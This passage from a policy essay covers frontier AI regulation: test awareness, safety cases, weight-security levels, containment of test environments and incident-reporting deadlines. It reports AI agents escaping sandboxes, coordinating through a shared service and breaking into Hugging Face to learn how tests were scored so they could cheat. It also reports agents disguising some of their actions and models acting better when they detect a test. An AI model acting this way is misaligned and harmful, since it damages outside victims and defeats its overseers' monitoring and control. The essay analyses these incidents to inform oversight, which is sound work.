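OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how much discretion this leaves. The company applies the framework's risk assessments to models it has released and, when the concern is that a model could get around human oversight, "in some cases internally". That would seem to exclude a model that only employees use, even if it might help one of them with a biological weapon. On the page announcing the framework, OpenAI (2026) says that its separate Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. Those practices may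 well be stricter, but a regulator would find it harder to enforce them.

Two proposals would reduce this discretion. California's plan calls for independent testing against state standards. Amodei's outline for a federal law would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). It would also let the government block a model that independent testers had found unsafe. Either proposal would close the gap before release, but both would do less to improve the quality of the tests, which is as much a scientific problem as a legal one.

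### Can anyone trust the results?

AI models can often tell a test from real use, so a model may behave well only when it is being tested. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic found in early 2026 that Opus 4.6 could tell the two apart even when it did not say so. Both versions of the November model said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic admits this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

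Counting how often a model's transcripts mention being tested is not enough to tell whether recognizing a test changes its behavior. In Anthropic's basic audit of Opus 4.7, fewer than 1% of transcripts mentioned evaluation. When researchers suppressed the patterns inside the model that represent being in a test, it became more deceptive, and the increase was larger than in earlier models, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. The model had apparently been behaving better partly because it recognized the test.

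This technique is one of the better remedies because testers can compare a model's behaviour with and without the suppressed patterns. Developers can also build tests from real tasks and monitor the model in everyday use inside the company. Anthropic does some of this by monitoring training and reviewing internal transcripts. None of these methods is complete, and Anthropic had not fully explained the Opus 4.7 result when it released the model. A regulator could reasonably require a developer to report how its results changed when it suppressed the model's awareness, and to treat a large change as a warning.

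Weak elicitation can cause a test to miss a dangerous capability. In the biology exercise, teams had significant practical trouble with the software around the model, which Anthropic did not necessarily blame on the model itself. A patient group that fixed those problems might have produced a plan that scored better than 3. Outside testers with their own tools help to guard against missed capabilities, and three organisations (the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR) examined the model before release.

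A safety margin helps too, as the virus example shows. Suppose the threshold is 40 correct answers out of 100, and the model would get 40% right over a very long series of such questions. On any one set of 100, its score would typically vary by about √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 5 through luck. About 24% of the time, it would score 36 or less and appear to be safely under the threshold. If the company had to act at 30 instead, the same model would score below that only about 2% of the time. The margin should be wider if the testers had little time or poor tools, because those also lower scores.

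Developers often have little time for testing. Before releasing Opus 4.7, Anthropic gave a nearly final draft of its alignment assessment, which covers whether the model behaves as intended, to another of its models for comment. The reviewing model wrote that Anthropic had prepared the assessment under time pressure and that questions about test awareness were still open. Anthropic broadly agreed and deserves some credit for publishing the criticism, but it still released the model.

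The obvious remedy is a minimum testing period before internal deployment and before release. A thirty-day wait would set a company back somewhat in a close race, but it would affect every company under the rule about equally. Testers can save time by starting on a nearly finished version of the model, but they then have to check that the last stage of training has not changed the results.

Other tests stop being informative because models have become too good at them. Opus 5.5 found 81.3% of the 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's collection, and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. Mythos 5.2 therefore missed about 190, which is 44% fewer than the roughly 342 that Opus 5.5 missed. Models in another generation or two will probably find nearly all of them, and developers will no longer be able to use the test to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

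A test can also stop distinguishing between models when their scores are close to zero. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened environment, and a model could solve most of them only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the environment in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The fall from 39% is real progress, but the last two figures differ by only three or four scenarios, which could be chance. A model could also score low by staying inside when it detects signs of a test.

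The usual answer is to set harder, open-ended tasks. The biology exercise is one, because knowing the literature isn't enough to get full marks, and graders can express the results in days of expert work saved. Such tasks cost more and depend on the graders' judgement. They also become outdated, so an agency should keep a list of approved tests and drop each one when most new models get nearly everything right.

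### Making the developer prove its case

In most testing, a developer can go ahead with a model unless someone finds a problem, so a rushed or badly designed test works in the developer's favour. A safety case instead requires the developer to present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. If the evidence is missing, the developer has to wait. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety-critical industries have long relied on safety cases.

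*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough both to develop and to deploy. A very short safety case for the model in the virus example might run as follows.

**Claim:** releasing the model to the public would not noticeably increase the chance that someone grows a dangerous virus.

1. The model knows enough to help, since it answered 46 of the 100 questions.
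2. Its filters block that help. Thirty outside specialists spent four weeks trying to get around them, and all failed.
3. Staff would notice if somebody later succeeded. In 50 drills they detected 48 attacks within a day, while growing the virus takes weeks.
4. Nobody can run the model without the filters, because the weights are secure.

This format lets a critic see exactly where to challenge the argument. The evidence for the filters is weaker than it sounds, because even if one specialist in 20 could get past them, a team of 30 would fail to do so about a fifth of the time. Thousands of people might try after release. The developer could reply that the drills cover this possibility, and the critic could ask whether the staff knew that a drill was coming. The final step also depends on the company's security, which no biology test would examine.

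In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before they continue frontier training. The main criticism is that nobody yet knows how to make one for the most capable models. The example above works because it relies on filters and human staff, whose failures we understand reasonably well. For a model that might deceive its developers or resist being switched off, the developer must argue either that the model couldn't do serious harm or that it wouldn't. Arguing that it couldn't gets harder as models become more capable, and arguing that it wouldn't requires evidence about how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

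Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gives another reason for doubt in a series of lectures. According to the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and none of the available fixes is reliable yet. If a developer reports that its model cheats less often, the model might therefore have become more honest or better at cheating without being detected.

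If no company can make an adequate safety case, requiring one amounts to a pause. Some people would welcome that, and others would reject the requirement because of it. An agency under pressure might instead accept a weak case, which would give a dangerous model official approval. A better start would be to require safety cases where the methods already exist, such as for the filters on a released model. The agency could extend the requirement to loss of control once researchers agree on what would count as evidence. Until then, a developer that can't explain why a model is safe should at least have to say so before it trains a stronger one.

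California's plan uses part of this approach but would not require a full safety case. According to Wiblin, companies would have to prove that they met the state's standards, and a court could bar further model development until they provided that proof.

### Limits on AI that builds AI

Testing depends on people having time to study a model before the next one arrives. That time may shrink if AI does more of the research. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, a model would design its successor without human input, and the successor would do the same.

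In September Anthropic judged that its model was speeding up the company's research only in line with existing trends, and said that outside tests by METR were consistent with this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR published a fuller study on 5 November, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a wide range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. A few days later, Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for accelerating research. Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings left Anthropic no basis for such confidence. Although METR's estimate referred to a newer internal model, he considers the two models fairly close in ability.

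One possible limit is a waiting period. Anthropic now bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

A longer wait could slow the rate at which a company builds new models. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build its first model, and each model cuts the time needed for the next by 30%. The second takes 84 days, the third 59, and by day 389 the company has built ten. If every new model has to wait 14 days before it can help build the next, the company has built five by then. With a 75-day wait, it has built two, and it finishes the third around day 413. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. But each cycle would still last at least as long as the wait,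 however fast the models become.

California's plan would limit computing power instead. Companies would report every quarter what share of their computing power they devote to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Even people who doubt the danger can easily justify disclosure, since nobody outside the companies now has regular figures.

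A cap is harder to design. Even if the law defined AI research so well that companies could not relabel it, a cap on the share of computing used for automated research would let that research grow as a company bought more chips. Under a 20% cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 for automated research, and if it bought another 100,000 it could use 40,000. A limit on the total amount of computing would avoid this, though it would restrict the largest company the most.

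Some critics think both ideas go too far, and others think they are too weak. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan depends on trustworthy regulators and would let established companies write the rules. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and he has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders. Another problem is that a wait that binds only Anthropic would mostly help its rival Google, where a manager said in September that the company was seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement.

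Timing may be California's most serious difficulty. By default, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Wiblin cites evidence that full recursive self-improvement might become possible in summer 2027, though this is an extrapolation and could easily be wrong. Legislators could pass an urgent measure that took effect immediately, but that requires two-thirds of both houses. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended. The cap on AI research may be dropped before then anyway. When the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the agencies' report, he mentioned standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but not the cap.

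## How well should a developer have to secure its models and its test environments?

A frontier developer should have to protect its model weights against criminals and dishonest employees, and to show that a model under test can't reach computers outside the test environment. Both demands are realistic, but current laws mostly let companies decide how much security is enough. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly almost met the first demand. They did worse on the second, since models from both companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests in 2026. Protecting weights against the most capable foreign intelligence services is much harder, and Anthropic says no leading developer can do it yet.

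A company can secure its model weights against intruders and still fail to contain the models it tests. For example, it might store the weights in a highly secure data centre but run its tests on computers with a poorly guarded route to the internet, through which a model could get out.

### Five levels of protection for the weights

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, most of them from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. For example, according to RAND's announcement of the study, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a company's machine-learning software,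 while the most capable states might have more than an 80% chance.

The researchers then described five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights that never leave the company's servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
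| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and dishonest employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, constant monitoring, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

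Suppose each layer of security stops four attacks out of five. An attack gets through two layers 4% of the time and four layers 0.16% of the time. A state that makes 100 independent attempts in a year would almost certainly get through two layers, but would have about a 15% chance of getting through four. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which they don't if one administrator's password opens all four and a thief steals it.

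Limiting how fast data can leave a developer's systems works because model weights are such large files. A thief sending two terabytes of weights at a gigabyte per second would finish in about half an hour. At a megabyte per second it would take 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure very useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

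Higher security levels slow research down more. SL1 and SL2 mostly consist of measures that any well-run technology company should take. At SL3, fewer researchers can work with the weights directly. Some experts wanted to cut the number to a few dozen at most, and others considered that unnecessary or impossible. SL4 reduces productivity and convenience much more. At SL5, an engineer could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault in a product.

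The levels summarise expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the best state hackers. RAND also said it had not written a complete standard or a system for checking compliance.

### From a scale to a standard

A legal minimum needs requirements that an auditor can check, such as keeping a log of everyone who has handled the weights. An auditor can't easily check whether a company "can likely thwart" a criminal gang. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 specific controls against 31 of the most likely kinds of attack. RAND adapted them from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards body, and expects a company to be able to introduce them in six to 12 months.

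The top level, SL5, has only a partial draft standard. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written with AI companies and government partners, begins with measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing secure buildings and buying special hardware. This order is sensible because a data centre outlasts many generations of models. According to TIME's *Exclusive Report*, a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government, found that all the leading AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. One of the study's authors warned that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade later. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

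Companies are well short of that. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below (ProtoThema, *No one is safe*, 2026). The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Anthropic had also admitted in August that its defences could not stop sophisticated insiders or advanced state hackers (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). That admission is fairly good evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate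 its own weaknesses.

The companies have taken some security measures. By July 2025 OpenAI had restricted which employees could discuss new projects, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms and blocked internet connections that lacked specific approval, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel's summary of another Financial Times report. However, RAND had said in 2024 that its most urgent recommendations were feasible within a year. If the December rating is right, the companies' failure to reach SL3 seems to be due more to their priorities than to technical limits.

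Even perfect security for a model's weights would not stop rivals from copying its abilities or learning the research methods behind it. A rival can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, which OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of using. Research methods are even harder to protect, because an employee can pass on an important idea in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting them. A legal minimum should probably start with the weights, since they are a single file that a thief can use immediately.

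### How OpenAI's agents got out

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards, so safety depended heavily on containment. Each agent was supposed to work in an isolated environment, without direct access to the internet or contact with agents on other tasks. Agents could get the software they needed through a shared internal service.

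According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents found flaws in that service that its maker had not known about. They used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied some of its private code. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

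The test contributed to the problem. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, some of which are probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, so that they could cheat. A developer could therefore reduce the danger by removing impossible tasks, though it can't count on finding them all.

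OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet; around this time an internal team sees some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm; staff trace it to ExploitGym but advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that someone has taken control of the shared service, and shut it down |
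| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in |
| 19 July | Another alarm at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the break-in to its agents, tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login details and was told that Hugging Face had already done so. Agents had first reached the internet nearly eight weeks earlier.

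OpenAI's alarms went off, but nobody understood what they meant, so better detection alone would not have fixed the problem. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were leaving messages for one another but let the run continue. When staff repaired the service in July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not know how significant those messages were.

Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI's own account. METR's team spent six days at the company, could not examine anything before 26 June, and was not asked to review OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. The missed warnings embarrass OpenAI, which makes its account of them more believable, but outsiders can't tell whether it missed others.

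OpenAI has since restricted its research computers' access to the internet, moved risky code into more strongly isolated environments and added a second, independent layer of network controls. It is also extending automated monitoring of the reasoning that models write out. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a serious warning, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The changes did not fully solve the problem, because another agent got around a restriction on internet access in September.

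Other developers have had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). OpenAI made much the same point in its reply to California's lawsuit over the attack (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If the problem is that common, the case for a rule that covers every developer is stronger.

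### Containment rules that an inspector could check

The July failures suggest four requirements, each of which an inspector could test without relying on the company's description of its own systems.

| Requirement | How an inspector could check it | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation that outsiders have tested | Have a skilled team spend two weeks trying to reach a harmless server outside the test environment | Agents got out through a shared service |
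| Live monitoring | Stage forbidden behaviour without warning and time the human response | Agents were on the internet for 11 days before the alarm that exposed them |
| Ability to stop a run | Pick a test at random, tell staff to stop it, and search for copies still running | Staff found and shut down one more version of the research model on 29 July, nine days after discovering the cause |
| Limits on credentials | Try every password and key within an agent's reach to see what it opens and when it expires | Many agents shared the same login details, which helped them gain wider access |

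The team that tests the isolation should use AI agents at least as capable as the model that the company plans to test, because human hackers might miss flaws that hundreds of cooperating agents would find. The team should work in a copy of the environment that contains no real secrets, so that a successful escape does no harm. It should also repeat the test, because an ordinary software change can open a new gap. OpenAI plans continuous automated tests of its own defences, but an outside team would be less likely to share OpenAI's assumptions about which services are safe.

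A few drills are not enough to test monitoring, because a team that misses one incident in ten would still catch all 20 incidents in 20 drills about 12% of the time. Automated drills are cheap, so an inspector could run hundreds, including some at night and during holidays. The inspector should also check that the monitors use records that agents cannot falsify, such as logs of network traffic. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs its monitors read.

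Staff might fail to press a stop button, so the rule should specify which alarms pause a run automatically until a named manager approves a restart. An inspector can check compliance by comparing the alarm records with what staff did next. If a company runs 10,000 tests a day and one in a thousand sets off a false alarm, it will have to investigate ten unnecessary pauses a day. At half an hour each, that is five hours of work a day, which a company with billions in revenue can afford.

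Strict containment also hampers research, because many tests are realistic only if the model can install software or browse websites. OpenAI had deliberately balanced security against usefulness. The strictest rules should apply when a developer tests hacking skills or switches off safeguards, while looser rules are enough for a model that is summarising documents with its normal safeguards on.

Poor containment can also endanger the weights. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI used stolen credentials to read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets in the company's own store. An agent with that kind of access poses much the same danger as a dishonest employee, one of the threats SL3 is meant to stop.

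### Should the law set a minimum?

Current laws are weaker than either set of requirements. SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois hold a developer to its own description of its security, so a developer that described SL2 protection and provided it would probably comply. None of the three laws sets a standard for test environments, and courts can't enforce the White House accord's promise to keep models from hacking other systems.

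The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure that holds it. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice must also say which attackers they intend to keep out. The list must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is roughly the group that SL3 covers.

Letting companies describe their own measures works worse for security than for most other practices. A developer can publish its biology test for experts to criticise, but publishing a detailed plan of its defences would help thieves, so the public version has to be vague. An inspector can review the full plan in confidence, but needs a standard to judge it against.

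Companies also have too little reason to choose strong security themselves, because outsiders would bear much of the harm from a theft. RAND's researchers accept that an organisation can reasonably set its own security goals only when it mainly risks its own money. Rosen expects stronger protection to slow development, and a common minimum would spread that delay across competitors. Anne Neuberger, a former senior official at the National Security Agency, said that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

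The main danger of a fixed minimum is that companies will work through the checklist and overlook their real weaknesses. A developer could meet 261 of the 262 controls and lose its weights because of the one it missed. RAND also points out that American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. The law should therefore combine the list with regular attempts by outsiders to steal a dummy file, and let a regulator update the list without waiting for the legislature.

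SL3 is a reasonable minimum for now, and developers should have a year to comply. Requiring SL4 or SL5 immediately would either stop much frontier research or encourage companies to claim a level they had not reached. Companies also can't reach those levels without help from the government, which holds classified information about what foreign hackers can do. Until it shares more of this information, the law could require developers to submit a plan with target dates for reaching SL4 and to design new data centres that can be upgraded.

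### Smaller developers and published weights

A fixed security minimum costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. Suppose SL3 requires 20 extra security specialists at $400,000 a year each. The total of $8 million is 1.6% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but 40% for one that earns $20 million. A small company could rent computers from a cloud provider that already meets many of the controls, though it would still have to manage its own staff and passwords.

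An exemption based only on revenue would be a mistake, because a stolen model is equally dangerous whatever its developer earns. Basing the duty on what the model can do would be better. A start-up whose model gives no meaningful help with weapons or hacking would need only ordinary security. If the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the start-up would have to meet SL3 or store the weights with a company that does.

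Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so those weights no longer need protection from theft. These developers also lose control of their models' safeguards. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a paper by Microsoft and Nvidia that warns that users can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour. Businesses that download such a model have to supply protections that the developer of a closed model would normally provide, and should check that nobody has tampered with the file.

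A security minimum could backfire, because a developer could avoid it by publishing its model's weights. To prevent this, the law should require an assessment of the risks before publication, while the developer can still decide against it. The duty to contain models under test should also apply to developers that publish weights, since a model can break out of a test environment months before anyone outside the company can download it.

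A ban on publishing weights would go much further. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July 2026 not to impose one. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face's experience supports this argument. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models mistook its work for an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

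Securing a closed model's weights does little for public safety if anyone can download a better model, and the European code exempts developers from its security commitment in that case. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them at certain tasks. If open models stay that close, strict weight security will matter mostly for the few most capable models, and only until open models catch up with each one.

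## Which incidents should a developer have to report, to whom and how fast?

A developer should have to notify a public authority within about three days when one of its models gets into someone else's computers without permission, or when someone steals a model's weights, even if nobody gets hurt. California's law defines reportable incidents so narrowly that it probably didn't cover most of the break-ins of 2026. A shorter deadline alone would therefore change little. A reporting rule also can't make a company report incidents it hasn't noticed, and a company that monitors its models badly will notice fewer of them.

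Anyone who writes an incident-reporting rule has to decide what counts as an incident, when the reporting period begins, who receives the report and how much of it becomes public.

### What should count as an incident?

SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
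2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Under the first category, if foreign hackers copied OpenAI's best model, OpenAI would not have to report the theft until it had led to an injury. By then the state could do little about the theft. The second category would also cover few incidents, because SB 53 counts only mass casualties or enormous damage as catastrophic.

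An analysis for the California Assembly describes amendments that limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. A narrow definition is still defensible, because a death is easy to recognise, whereas engineers can disagree about whether a program that opened the wrong file was out of control. A small state office can also read a few serious reports more carefully than thousands of minor ones.

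However, if developers report only injuries, the state can't learn from near misses. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, says that SB 53 did not cover the incidents in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' computers. One was a previously undisclosed case from May 2026, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The state could use such incidents to learn how containment fails before a failure kills someone.

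Newsom's order of September 2026 asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to a CalMatters story republished by KPBS. The agencies' November report recommended wider reporting. A new definition of a reportable incident will have to separate serious events from trivial ones. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a week and one in 10,000 crosses some boundary, perhaps by opening a web page that its instructions prohibited. If the company had to report every crossing, it would file 100 reports a week, and an official might overlook a serious one.

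Two tiers of reporting would solve most of this problem. A developer would have to give prompt notice if a model entered an outside system without permission, used passwords it had not been given or hid its actions from monitors, or if model weights left the company without authorisation. The developer would log smaller events and send the log to California every quarter, along with the summaries of internal risks that large developers already have to submit.

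The exception for evaluations is sensible if it stays narrow. Researchers sometimes tempt a model to deceive them, and a duty to report every time it does would discourage them from running these tests. But if a model under test affects a computer outside the test environment, the computer's owner has the same problem as any other victim. A wider definition should therefore exempt only behaviour that stays inside the test.

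### When should the clock start?

The existing rules differ in what starts the clock as well as in how long it runs.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| California, SB 53, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that risk | A suitable authority, such as the police |
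| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief | DIGIT, the state's new AI office |
| New York, RAISE Act, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that risk | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
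| California's November proposal | 48 hours | Not yet settled | The state |

SB 53 does not define "discover", so Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies' lawyers to settle on a definition themselves. Suppose an alarm goes off on 1 March, an engineer concludes on 4 March that an agent has probably broken into another company, and a full investigation confirms this on 20 March. With a 15-day deadline, the report would be due on 16 March, 19 March or 4 April, depending on which of these events counts as discovery.

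New York's wording deals with this better. According to National Law Review, the 72 hours can begin when a company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the company can't always wait for its investigation to finish. In the example, the report would probably be due on 7 March. An alarm alone should not normally start the 72 hours, since most alarms are false. But staff should have to record when each serious alarm went off and who looked into it, so an official can later judge when the company had reason to believe something was wrong.

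The main argument for a short deadline is that it may give other people time to protect themselves. If a hospital learns right away that an agent has stolen its passwords, it can change them, but two weeks later somebody may already have used them. Even a 72-hour deadline can be too long, though. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so a notice sent within that deadline could have arrived after the attack was over.

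A short deadline also has drawbacks, because early accounts of an incident are often wrong and the people who could write the report are usually busy stopping the damage. The usual solution is to ask for a brief report first and a fuller one later. Under the EU Code, developers send a brief first report, updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and then a final report within 60 days. California and New York let developers amend their first reports. If the first report needs only a page, 72 hours is plenty of time, and 48 is manageable.

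Another advantage of the EU Code is that its deadline depends on the type of harm. A disruption of the power grid needs a response within days, while an infringement of fundamental rights may take longer to establish. Oddly, a company gets twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, possibly because a breach can spread to other victims and the model's part in a death may be hard to establish.

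California's 24-hour rule rarely works as an emergency alert, because it applies only to events that count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories require that harm has already occurred. If a model had just gained control of a chemical plant without deceiving its developer or hurting anyone, the rule would not clearly apply. A better rule would require developers to alert the authorities whenever they have good reason to expect death or serious injury, whatever category the event belongs to.

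### A late report from Australia

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September. If it had been required to report within a set time of learning about the incident, it would have missed any deadline shorter than 10 days, and it would have met a 15-day deadline only if it learned on or after 26 August.

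| If OpenAI discovered it on | 48-hour deadline | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 3 August | 4 August | 16 August |
| 25 August | 27 August | 28 August | 9 September |
| 26 August | 28 August | 29 August | 10 September |
| 31 August | 2 September | 3 September | 15 September |

A report on 10 September would have missed both a 72-hour deadline and the EU's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, whichever day in August OpenAI discovered the incident. Even a discovery on 31 August would have required a report by 5 September under the five-day rule. The report would have missed a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had discovered the incident before 26 August.

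But these deadlines apply only to events that meet the legal definition, and the Medicare incident probably doesn't meet California's. Nobody is known to have died or suffered bodily injury, which rules out the first and third categories, and opening some files is far less serious than the mass harm covered by the second.

The fourth category is less clear. Its evaluation exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, so it might not exclude the incident even if the agent was taking a test of hacking skill. But the category also requires that the agent deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and getting into a website is not enough to meet that requirement. SB 53's deadline would therefore not have applied to the incident.

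Even a strict reporting deadline would have left the Australian government waiting for weeks, because OpenAI took at least 44 days to discover the incident. It then took at most 40 days to report it. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, it could have complied fully and still not told the government until 4 August or later, at least 47 days after the agent opened the files.

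A reporting deadline that runs from discovery does not penalize slow detection and can even reward it. Suppose one company reviews its agents' activity every day and another every three months. The first will have to report an incident within days, while the second can go weeks without reporting it and still meet the deadline. If publicity about incidents drives customers away, the second company is better off.

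A fair rule would start the reporting period when the company knew about the incident, or should have known given the monitoring that a competent developer would have in place. If the period started when the incident happened, a company could break the law before it had any chance to comply. The "should have known" standard needs a separate duty to monitor, so that officials and courts can compare the company's monitoring with what was required. The report should also give the dates of the incident, the first alarm and the discovery. California's law requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, which officials need to check the 15-day deadline.

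### Who should receive the report, and who should see it?

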